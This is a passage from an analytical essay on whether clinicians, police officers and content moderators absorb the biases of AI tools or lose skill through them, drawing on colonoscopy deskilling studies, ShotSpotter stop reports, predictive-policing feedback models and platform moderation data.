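One clinician's scan rate, with no comparison group, is weak evidence. SickKids calls Rickard's improvement a direct result of her exposure to the model, but her rate could also have fallen because she had three more years of experience or because other doctors referred a different mix of children to her. According to *The silent trial*, the developers counted a child as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, so Rickard could have learned much the same pattern by following her own patients. It is also unclear how many of the model's predictions she saw. In the first phase of the trial, from August to December 2020,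 a separate research team recorded the predictions and kept them from the clinical team. She presumably learned them through her work overseeing the model.

Fewer scans are a benefit only if children with an obstruction still get their diagnosis in time. Rickard may have become better at telling obstructed kidneys from others, or she may have required more evidence before ordering a scan. Either change would reduce the number of scans and raise the share that found an obstruction. Counting the obstructions among children she did not scan would distinguish between these explanations, but the hospital's account does not include that count.

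Kwong and colleagues recognise that the same process could do harm. If the model had underestimated the risk in one group of children, Rickard might have started to scan too few of them, and their records would have contained no advice from the model to explain why. The team suggests limiting clinicians' exposure to a model under test, especially where one person provides most of the critical care.

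Medical Xpress (2024) reported that the team was moving on to clinical trials. Even when the model is accurate, a trial will underestimate what it adds if the clinicians in the unaided comparison group have already learned from it.

### What remains when prompts stop

Hospitals have used computer prompts since the 1970s. In *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man*, McDonald (1976) tested a system of 390 rules, one of which prompted doctors to check the potassium level of patients taking a diuretic. Nine doctors in training worked about two months with the prompts and about two months without them, with some starting with the prompts and others starting without. They responded to 51% of 327 events with prompts and 22% of 385 events without them.

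Whether doctors had their prompted or unprompted months first made no statistically significant difference overall. If the prompts had taught the doctors much, those who had them first should have done better in their unprompted months than those who had not yet seen any. With only nine doctors, McDonald could have missed a modest effect. The doctors also had little chance to learn, since they received about 36 prompts each and so saw fewer than a tenth of the rules on average.

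The doctors may not have had much to learn from the reminders. McDonald blamed the errors on the limits of human attention, and Tang, in *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, adds that the reminders probably reflected what the doctors already intended to do. In *Physician response to computer reminders* (McDonald, Wilson and McCabe, 1980), doctors did not respond significantly more often when the reminders included references to the medical literature. The references also did not get them to read the articles, although reprints were available on the spot.

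Doctors at a Paris teaching hospital followed guidelines on preventing blood clots more often when software advised them, but returned to their earlier level each of the three times it was removed. *A clinical decision support system for prevention of venous thromboembolism* (Durieux, 2000) covered 1,971 orthopaedic patients, with the software on for three ten-week periods and off for four. Doctors followed the guidelines in 94.9% of cases with the software and 82.8% without it. The study left a four-week gap between periods, so it could not detect a habit that lasted only days or weeks. The tissue experiments, which found carry-over, tested people immediately afterwards.

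For 18 months in a controlled trial of antibiotic prescribing, some doctors got suggestions of alternative treatments, some had to justify their prescriptions, and some saw how their prescribing compared with that of the best performers. In the year after these prompts ended, inappropriate prescribing rose again, and only the doctors who had seen the comparisons still did significantly better than the control group, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The comparisons gave those doctors information about their own behaviour that they could not easily have got otherwise.

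Reminders had a more lasting effect in Denmark. General practices there are supposed to check their blood-testing devices every month by also sending a sample to a laboratory. In *The effectiveness of computer reminders for improving quality assessment for point-of-care testing* (2013), Kousgaard, Siersma and colleagues sent electronic reminders to practices that had missed a month. They randomly divided 286 practices into two groups, which received the reminders at different times. The table shows the average number of checks per practice, out of a possible eight.

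| Four-month period | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| First | 3.76 (reminders on) | 2.35 |
| Second | 3.41 | 3.81 (reminders on) |
| Third | 3.18 | 2.83 |

The early group kept most of its gain for eight months after the reminders stopped. The late group lost about two-thirds of what it had gained between the first and second periods. A general campaign ran throughout, which probably explains why the late group improved before it got any reminders and may also explain some of the persistence. The checks are also routine work that a practice can schedule or assign to a member of staff, so the practices may have changed how they organised the work without anybody judging patients differently.

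None of these prompts gave doctors a new way to tell which patients had a problem. A reminder to do something doctors already believe in can work without changing their beliefs, which may be why most of the effects faded. A model that sorts patients into types, however, gives doctors a way to tell patients apart that they may come to believe in.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* tested physicians with this kind of false classification. An AI labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment that actually worked equally well for everyone in one experiment and for nobody in the other. In both, the physicians saw who recovered, yet they gave the treatment more often to the patients labelled highly sensitive and judged it more effective for them. Treating one type of patient more often also produces more recoveries that happen to follow treatment, much as extra policing produces more catches.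 The physicians judged groups that the AI had defined, so the experiments show that a false belief can form but not that it would affect decisions about unlabelled patients.

### Finding adenomas without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, particularly adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen during the exam. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues tested whether doctors who use such AI find fewer adenomas when working without it. It is the clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite as evidence of deskilling.

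Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports this as a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

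The study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Zhou points out that it did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find, or make clear how patients came to be in the later group. The share of women fell from 62% in the earlier group to 55% in the later one, which should have raised detection because doctors find adenomas more often in men. After adjustment for differences in patients and doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period.

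Two of the study's researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. But each doctor performed only about 34 later colonoscopies, so individual results are unreliable. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez treats the finding as an early signal that still needs confirmation.

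Later research has not confirmed it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian doctors perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
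|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Polyp detection did not change significantly in either group between the first and last phases. The apparent gain among less experienced doctors almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors, because some of those who found the fewest polyps did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The results are precise enough that a lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, at least for polyps of this size.

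Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because the doctors there were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. A Japanese study counts against this explanation. Over three years, 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that in the colonoscopies without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve and the others did not change significantly.

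Both follow-up studies could have missed a small loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues say that doctors in the Japanese study may have improved with practice over three years, which could hide a decline due to AI. Their own trial has the same problem, because the less experienced doctors did their last-phase colonoscopies about 17 months after their first-phase ones. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

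Learning with AI might even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked independently. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but the result fits Glickman and Sharot's finding that accurate advice improved people's own estimates.

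If the Polish result is real, it also affects how researchers should interpret trials of AI. Budzyń and colleagues asked whether earlier trials had exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided detection had already declined. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. In Toronto, exposure may have improved the clinician's unaided decisions, which would create a bias in the opposite direction.

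### How to tell absorbed bias from deskilling

Absorbed bias, in which people carry the machine's errors over into their own judgment, makes them worse at the cases the machine gets wrong. Deskilling makes them worse more generally, or mainly at the cases they had left to the machine because it handled them well.

In an invented example, an AI finds nearly all raised polyps but misses most flat ones. Four groups of doctors examine similar patients without AI, and each group's patients have 100 raised and 100 flat polyps in total.

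| Doctors | Raised polyps found | Flat polyps found | All polyps found | Raised share of those found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never used AI | 80 | 60 | 140 | 57% |
| General deskilling | 70 | 50 | 120 | 58% |
| Deskilling only where the AI was good | 60 | 60 | 120 | 50% |
| Absorbed bias | 80 | 40 | 120 | 67% |

The three groups that used AI have the same overall detection rate, so researchers cannot tell them apart by that rate alone. They can instead score people's unaided work separately on the cases the machine gets right and the cases it gets wrong, as in the tissue experiments. With a real system, they must first find out which cases are which.

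The cases the AI gets wrong and the cases it gets right should be equally hard for humans. An AI's errors may often fall on difficult cases, where doctors who have lost skill in general would also do worst. Vicente and Matute's tissue samples avoided this problem. The doctors' errors should also go in the same direction as the AI's. Doctors who have absorbed an AI's tendency to miss flat polyps should miss more of them, not report more that aren't there.

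In ordinary colonoscopies nobody knows how many polyps the doctor missed, but the mix of polyps found can still help distinguish absorbed bias from the two kinds of deskilling. In the table, the share of found polyps that are raised goes up with absorbed bias, goes down with deskilling where the AI was good, and hardly changes with general deskilling. This check works only if the patients in each group have a similar mix of polyps.

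The Polish results offer weak evidence of this kind. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, though the drop was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, stayed at about 0.06, so any loss seems to have been in less advanced growths. In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, the extra adenomas that doctors found with AI were mostly smaller than 10 mm. The Polish doctors may have stopped looking as hard for small growths that the AI was good at finding, which would be deskilling rather than absorbed bias. This would also help explain why the Norwegian trial, which ignored polyps under 5 mm, found no loss. However, this evidence is based on only about 90 advanced adenomas.

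Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it, which shows that they deferred to the absence of an alert. The experiment measured this effect only while the AI was on. Testing the readers on similar cancers with the AI off, after a period of regular use, would show whether they had come to miss such cancers on their own.

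The studies in this section could detect the following.

| Study | General loss of skill | Absorbed bias |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney scans in Toronto | No, because a scan rate does not measure accuracy | No, for the same reason |
| Withdrawn prompts | Only a change in how often doctors did a recommended task | No, because the prompts had no known error to look for |
| False patient labels | No | Only the formation of a false belief |
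| Polish colonoscopies | Yes, while AI remained in use for other patients | No |
| Norwegian colonoscopies | Yes, after removal, for polyps of 5 mm or more | No |
| Japanese colonoscopies | Yes, while AI remained in use for other patients | No |

The three colonoscopy studies did not record which kinds of polyp the AI tends to miss, so they could not detect whether clinicians had absorbed its bias. Their results therefore do not contradict the laboratory evidence that people can adopt a machine's errors.

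Doctors are unlikely to notice either kind of loss by themselves. Rottman, Caddick and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* that doctors have no reliable way to learn of their diagnostic errors. A patient may never get the correct diagnosis, or may get it from another doctor who does not tell the first. A doctor who overlooks a flat polyp usually sees nothing wrong at the time, and if it turns into cancer years later, someone else may find it.

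## Police officers and alerts about places and people

Police officers in Chicago must write down their reasons for suspicion whenever they stop somebody they suspect of a crime. Some of their reports cite past automated alerts as a reason, even though no new alert had prompted the stop.

### Gunshot alerts as a reason for a stop

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects bangs and works out where they came from. When its software flags a sound as possible gunfire, an employee of the company listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. In Chicago, an analyst at a police centre then asked dispatchers to send officers to the spot.

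The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers the 50,176 alerts that officers were sent to between January 2020 and May 2021. The sensors were in 12 police districts, two of which produced almost a quarter of the alerts. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 alerts, or 9.1%. Another 8,346 had no recorded outcome, and leaving them out raises the figure to 10.9%.

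The true share of alerts set off by gunfire is probably higher than 9.1%. City Journal, a policy magazine, points out that a shooter may use a revolver, which leaves no casings behind, or pick the casings up, and that police may fail to find them. Even so, officers who answered these alerts usually found nothing to confirm them.

Officers documented stops after only 1,056 alerts, and found guns after 152 of those. The inspectors then looked for stop reports that mentioned the system but did not match any alert. They found 1,366 and read 72, picking one at random from each of the 12 districts in each of six quarters. In 13 of the 72, the officer had responded to a particular alert but filed the stop under another number. In 10, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for something they did during it.

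In one of the ten stops, officers patrolling an area "known for its high volume" of alerts shone a spotlight at a car parked too far from the kerb. The passenger reached towards his waist and bent forward, and his hands trembled when the officers spoke to him. They patted him down, citing his behaviour and the "known violent area", and found no weapon. In another, a man crossing the street gave officers the finger. They noticed something heavy in his hoodie pocket and thought it might be a gun, partly because of the many alerts nearby, but it was not. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest, of a man who ran from the police and threw a loaded pistol onto a roof.

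Of the field evidence, these ten reports come closest to showing a machine's pattern becoming an officer's reason for suspicion. The officers applied an area's history of alerts to people the machine had never flagged and could not have flagged, because it detects sounds. They were therefore not deferring to an alert about the person in front of them. But the system was still running, so the reports do not show carry-over.

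### What the stop reports cannot show

The ten reports cannot show how common the practice was. They are 14% of the 72 sampled, which would amount to about 190 of the 1,366 reports, but the inspectors took one report per district and quarter regardless of how many there were, so a quiet district counted as much as a busy one. The inspectors also read only reports that named the system, so they would have missed an officer who had the alerts in mind but wrote "high-crime area". They did not compare these reports with ones from before the sensors arrived, when officers may have stopped the same kinds of people and given other reasons.

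The reports also cannot show what the officers believed. US courts do not accept presence in a high-crime area as enough to justify a stop, but they let it count alongside other grounds. An officer who has already decided to stop somebody therefore has a legal motive to mention the alerts afterwards. In all three reports that the Chicago Office of Inspector General reproduced to illustrate the practice, the officers also gave other reasons, such as gang activity or the person's movements, so readers cannot tell whether they would have acted without the alerts.

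The alert count could affect whom police stop even if officers cite it only afterward, to justify a stop. If supervisors and courts accept that justification, officers need less other evidence to stop somebody in an area with many alerts than in one with few.

Alert counts are a poor way to compare areas because they depend on where the sensors are. The inspectors cite research from Washington, DC, in which residents called 911 about only 12.4% of shootings. At that rate, if sensors caught every shot, police would hear of about eight times as many shootings in a district with sensors as in an identical one without them. The real difference is probably smaller. In Durham, North Carolina, ShotSpotter more than doubled gunshot notifications in the area it covered, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*.

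City Journal argues that police put the sensors in minority neighbourhoods because gun violence is concentrated there, and that there is no good evidence of bias in the choice. If so, part of the difference in alerts reflects a real difference in gunfire. But an officer who compares alerts from a district with sensors and a district without them will still overestimate the difference in gunfire.

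The magazine also cites a finding by a researcher named Piza that Chicago's system did not add to existing racial disparities in arrests and stops. This is evidence against a large effect on the racial mix of the people police stop. It is weaker evidence about whether alerts make officers more suspicious of everybody on certain blocks, because that could happen without changing the mix much, especially if the surrounding blocks have similar residents.

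Officers could also stop trusting individual alerts, which seldom led to anything in Chicago, and still grow more suspicious of an area because it produces so many.

### Software that learns from the patrols it directs

ShotSpotter reacts to sounds, so a police stop does not make another alert more likely. But some predictive policing software uses crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police then produce new records in the places it sends them.

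In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program, on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum's summary, HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), reports that the algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to poorer neighbourhoods with many minority residents, where they had already recorded most drug crimes. Estimates from public health surveys suggested that drug use was much more widespread. Isaac told Mic, a news site, that police basically use such software to validate their own decisions. An officer who sees the program pick the usual neighbourhoods may take this as independent confirmation, although the program learned the pattern from police records.

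The test was a simulation, and The Markup (2021) notes that it did not involve any predictions police had received. One objection was that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum and Isaac answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that their data also came from crime reports. But drug records depend more on where officers go than burglary records do, because police find much drug crime by looking for it, whereas victims report most burglaries.

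*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. The simplest version has two areas, A and B, and one officer.

1. The urn holds one ball for each crime on record, in one colour for area A and another for area B.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the area of that colour.
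3. The officer comes across a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
4. If the officer finds a crime, a ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Otherwise nothing changes.

When the two areas have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run share of A balls is random, and an even split would be luck. The share follows a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on the starting numbers. If police start with 20 records from A and 10 from B, A will end up with two-thirds of the patrols on average, give or take about 8 percentage points. The original imbalance persists because the officer learns nothing about an area on days spent elsewhere.

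When the crime rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, even if the difference is small. With *n* for an area's number of balls and *λ* (lambda) for its crime rate, the next ball to go in belongs to A with probability

*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>*λ*<sub>B</sub>).

B's extra crime therefore counts twice, because each visit there finds more crime and earlier finds have already led to more visits. If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%. It should be 52% if patrols are meant to be in proportion to crime.

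This can take a very long time. Ignoring chance, the number of balls for A grows as the 10/11 power of the number for B. If each area started with 100 records, B would have twice as many as A only after police had recorded about 205,000 crimes in B and 102,000 in A. The loop runs faster when the crime rates are further apart or when old records lose weight, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in two Oakland areas, using estimates of drug crime and giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. The area with more estimated drug crime should have had 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them.

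Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in no matter where the officer is. In the model, giving them half the weight would leave the busier Oakland area with about 60% of the patrols, only 3 percentage points too many. This assumes residents everywhere report crime in proportion to how much there is, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

Their remedy is to discard a larger share of the finds from places where police go more often. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the software ignores 90% of the crimes officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. This has the same purpose as dividing finds by checks, which would have corrected the commander's mistake in the earlier two-district example. In simulations, the remedy brought the patrols close to the correct split.

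### The officer missing from the model

The officer in the urn model goes where the software sends him and discovers crime at its true rate. He has no beliefs, and the loop would arise even if officers were perfectly fair. In HRDAG's summary, Lum describes the police as believing that the places they are sent to have the most crime. Neither her simulation nor the urn model tests this claim, though it is plausible. In Hübert and Little's models, by contrast, the officer's own beliefs are mistaken.

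If only the software has learned the skewed pattern, switching it off ends its influence on patrols, though the skewed records remain. If officers have learned the pattern too, they may keep going to the same places and judging people there more harshly after the software is gone.

Officers who have learned the pattern would also weaken the remedy, which corrects for how often they visit an area but not for how they behave there. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, but officers look harder in A because the software has often sent them there, so they record crimes on 12% of their visits to A. The corrected urn would treat 12% as A's true rate and give it 54.5% of the patrols. The error is limited, but it would look like a real difference in crime.

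### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a trial to examine whether real predictions change whom officers arrest, which simulations cannot show. The trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and instructions to patrol them when they had time. On days chosen at random, the boxes came from an algorithm instead of a police analyst, and officers were not told which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

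The table shows Black and Latino people's shares of the arrests of Black, Latino and white people in each whole division.

| Division | Black, analyst days | Black, algorithm days | Latino, analyst days | Latino, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 11.5% | 10.8% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| North Hollywood | 14.9% | 14.9% | 57.4% | 57.5% |
| Southwest | 66.4% | 67.3% | 29.7% | 30.0% |

The shares barely differed, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is good evidence that replacing the analyst with the algorithm did not noticeably change the ethnic mix of arrests. Total arrests did not rise significantly either.

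But these totals could easily hide a bias inside the boxes, because only about 3% of the arrests on analyst days and 6% of those on algorithm days took place in a box. Arrests in the boxes rose from 169 when the analyst chose them to 326 when the algorithm did. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to more crime in the algorithm's boxes, because arrests per reported crime did not rise significantly in any division and fell in one. Black and Latino people made up 88% of the arrests in the analyst's boxes and 90% of those in the algorithm's. That difference is well within chance, but there were too few arrests to rule out a modest effect.

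The trial was also not designed to detect whether officers absorbed suspicion from the maps. Officers got a map every day, so if being told that a box was risky made them more suspicious of people in it, this would have happened on both algorithm days and analyst days and cancelled out in the comparison. The trial would also have missed a lasting change, because the same divisions switched between the two kinds of map, and anything officers learned on algorithm days would have affected their arrests on analyst days. Detecting either effect would have required a comparison with officers who got no maps.

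The researchers counted arrests, not stops or searches. They note that the Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, 1.6% of which are arrests. They think it unlikely that the predictions led to more stops without more arrests. Such an increase is easier to imagine given the Chicago reports, in which nine of the ten stops that cited past alerts ended without an arrest.

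The algorithm in the trial used crimes reported to the police, which are less prone to the feedback loop than crimes that officers discover themselves. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom had helped to develop the algorithm, limit their conclusion to this kind of system. They are more pessimistic about programs that use arrests, personal information, or crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

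### When police distrust predictions

Officers in Los Angeles patrolled the predicted boxes only in their spare time, so an officer who did not trust the map could largely ignore it and would learn little from its predictions. That officer might avoid both deference and carry-over, but could also miss the benefit of an accurate forecast.

Some police departments have dropped the software. Motherboard, a technology news site, reported that Richmond, California, cancelled its contract with PredPol and that nearby Milpitas had done so in 2014. Local authorities doubted that predicting a crime would help them prevent it. A department's decision to cancel doesn't show whether its officers had followed the predictions or what they had come to believe about the places on the map. Officers may reject a program as useless because it picks the neighbourhoods they already suspect, and rejecting it for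 that reason would not make them less suspicious of those neighbourhoods.

### Searches compared with the suspects an officer has met

Even without AI alerts, police officers learn about crime from selected cases. One way to check whether their suspicions reflect those cases is to compare the people each officer searches with the suspects that officer has met.

*Officer bias, over-patrolling, and ethnic disparities in stop and search* (Vomfell and Stewart, 2021) covers 36,028 searches by 1,194 officers of West Midlands Police in England between April 2014 and September 2018. For each officer and half-year, it compares the ethnic mix of the people searched with two baselines: the suspects in the reported crimes the officer had responded to, and the residents of the areas the officer patrolled. A ratio of 1 means a group's share of searches equals its share of the baseline.

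| Ethnic group | Searches relative to suspects met | Searches relative to residents on patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.56 | 1.03 |
| Black | 1.41 | 1.78 |
| White | 0.84 | 0.88 |

These figures are for the median officer. The suspect ratios for Asian and Black people are very uncertain, with those for Black people ranging from 0.41 to 12.37 across officers. The comparison with residents is more certain. For 86% of officers, the probability that Black people made up a larger share of their searches than of their patrol area's residents was above 95%.

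Vomfell and Stewart found that officers who met more Black suspects searched fewer Black people, after accounting for the patrol area, the officer's team and several personal characteristics. But officers who met more Asian suspects searched more Asian people. The results therefore do not support a general rule that officers learn whom to suspect from the suspects they meet.

They do not rule it out either, because the study compared officers who differed in ways the model may not capture. Officers with many suspects in their reported cases may spend more time responding to calls and less time looking for people to search. These suspects are also only part of an officer's experience, which includes searches, colleagues' stories and unrecorded encounters. None of the cases came from a system that researchers had deliberately skewed.

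A place-based alert could also widen disparities in searches without changing officers' judgment. In the study, the median officer patrolled areas with 1.37 times the Black share of the whole force's territory, and 1.16 times the Asian share. Disparities in where officers patrol multiply disparities in whom they search there. If an officer patrols areas with 1.37 times the territory's Black share and searches Black people at 1.78 times their share of residents there, the officer searches them at about 2.4 times their share of the territory's residents. An alerting system that sent this officer to areas with a still larger Black share would increase that disparity.

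For the same reason, the overall disparity could fall after withdrawal just because the force changed its patrols, even if officers were no less biased. To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare each officer's searches with the people in the areas that officer patrolled, before and after withdrawal. Vomfell and Stewart acknowledge that even this comparison is imperfect, because the people on the street at a given time may differ from the residents in the census.

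### After Chicago switched off the alerts

Chicago's contract with ShotSpotter ended on 22 September 2024. Officers who had received gunshot alerts for years stopped getting them, while officers in districts without sensors saw little change. Comparing the two groups could show whether the alerts' influence on officers' judgment persists after the alerts stop, but the analyses published so far cover crime, survival and response times.

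The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. In areas that had had ShotSpotter sensors, police reached the most urgent emergencies 2.36 minutes faster in 2025, and violent crime fell by 11.3%. Elsewhere, police reached such emergencies 1.10 minutes faster. The project suggests that officers who no longer had to answer alerts were free for other emergencies. This is consistent with *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023), which found that about 70 alert dispatches a day delayed responses to emergency calls.

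City politicians and the company dispute the project's analysis. According to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report*, the company argued that the analysis should have covered calls about gunfire instead of all emergencies. Robert Vargas, the sociologist who wrote the analysis, defended including all emergencies but acknowledged that he had not set out to establish causation. Violent crime could have fallen for other reasons, such as new prevention programmes.

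A different analysis suggests that the system may have saved lives. *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago* (Hecke, 2026) describes a working paper on more than 41,000 shooting victims. Near the borders between police districts with and without sensors, victims were less likely to die on the side with sensors. The difference would amount to about 49 fewer deaths a year, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers calculated that settling the question by standard methods would take about 87 years of data.

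None of these results shows whether officers are still suspicious of places that used to produce many alerts. Faster responses may reflect a lighter workload, and a fall in crime does not directly measure how much evidence officers require before they stop somebody.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Investigatory Stop Report*, an online dashboard, shows stops over time, the reported race of the officer and the person stopped, and the factors that led to the stop. Researchers could use these data to compare areas that had many alerts with areas that had similar levels of gun crime but few alerts. Stops in response to alerts should have ended when the alerts did. If officers had learned the pattern of alerts, their other stops should have remained unusually frequent in areas that had many alerts, and should more often have turned up nothing.

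Officers who joined those districts after September 2024 would make a useful comparison, since they never received the alerts. If longer-serving officers stop people on weaker grounds than the newer officers do on the same streets, the difference could be carry-over from the alerts. It could also come from age, experience or assignment, so researchers would need to know whether the same gap existed in districts that never had sensors. New officers might also pick up the pattern from their colleagues, which would narrow the gap even though the carry-over remained.

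The stated reasons for stops would be harder to interpret. Officers may have replaced "many ShotSpotter alerts" with "high-crime area" because the alerts were out of date, while their suspicion stayed the same. Some may have made more stops simply because they had more time. The records are also incomplete. Injustice Watch, a Chicago newsroom, reports that the agency that investigates police misconduct has repeatedly complained of missing documents, and that one of the agency's inquiries found a pattern of unreported stops.

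Other cities that gave up ShotSpotter could provide further comparisons. NCJA, an association of criminal justice agencies, notes that Chicago joined a list of cities that had done so over the previous decade. Any comparison would be complicated because these cities did not drop the system at random. A city may drop it because alerts lead to few arrests or because residents object to the policing that follows, and either could also change how officers make stops.

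Chicago may soon have gunshot alerts again. Voters backed their return in a November 2026 referendum, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. Two weeks later, the city council gave officials 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay, as the television reporter Joanie Lum (2026) writes in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*. If the alerts return, researchers could test whether any change in police stops since September 2024 reverses.

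## Content moderators and machine-filled review queues

Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, mostly see posts that software or other users have flagged, whereas police officers see much of a district without any alert.

### How a post reaches a moderator

The software that checks Facebook posts includes tools that look for copies of banned material and classifiers that estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) says that, depending on a classifier's result, the company can leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. YouTube says its similar system may act automatically on a video it rates as very likely to break the rules, but in most cases only flags the video for human review. Moderators therefore get the uncertain cases, plus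 posts that users have reported. People can appeal when their posts are removed.

The width of that band depends on the rule. The table covers Facebook posts that Meta removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. The last column compares the number of posts restored after a complaint with the number of complaints.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Restored per 100 complaints |
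|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16 |
| All removals | 23.8 million | 81% | 35 |

Much of the automation deals with spam. Without spam, the automated share falls to about two-thirds. People handle most bullying cases because, as Meta's *How review teams work* explains, whether something is bullying often depends on the relationship between the people involved.

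Platforms are giving moderators a smaller share of the work. TikTok removed about 104 million posts in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. At Meta, large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, have replaced half of all requests for human review, according to a Financial Times story summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will still make the most complex and consequential decisions, including the final ones on appeals against disabled accounts.

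### Why the queue differs from what people post

Most of what people see on a platform breaks no rule. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put violent and graphic content at 0.15% to 0.16% of Facebook views in late 2025. A moderator checking views at random would go through about 650, on average, to find one example.

The queue is meant to contain a much higher share of violations than that. Moderators at Meta used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them minor or clearly harmless. The company now ranks cases by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. In 2025 it also began using LLMs to screen out some posts that it was "highly confident" were harmless, so that reviewers could focus on more likely violations, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

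A moderator who treated the queue as a random sample would think the platform far worse than it is. Automation also removes many blatant violations that might otherwise help moderators keep a steady threshold.

A skewed classifier also distorts the middle band, though less obviously. Suppose moderators review posts that score between 50 and 90 out of 100, and the classifier scores posts in one dialect 20 points too high. A harmless post that should have scored 40 gets a 60 and enters the queue. Another harmless post that should have scored 75 gets a 95 and comes down automatically, as does a real violation that should have scored 80.

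For that dialect, the queue now holds posts that deserved scores between 30 and 70. Moderators see many harmless posts in the dialect and few of the clearer violations, so flags on the dialect look unreliable. They don't see the harmless posts that the classifier removed automatically, unless the authors appeal. As with group B in the first section's table, moderators may become too dismissive of flags on the dialect or too suspicious of the dialect itself.

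### Dialects that classifiers flag more often

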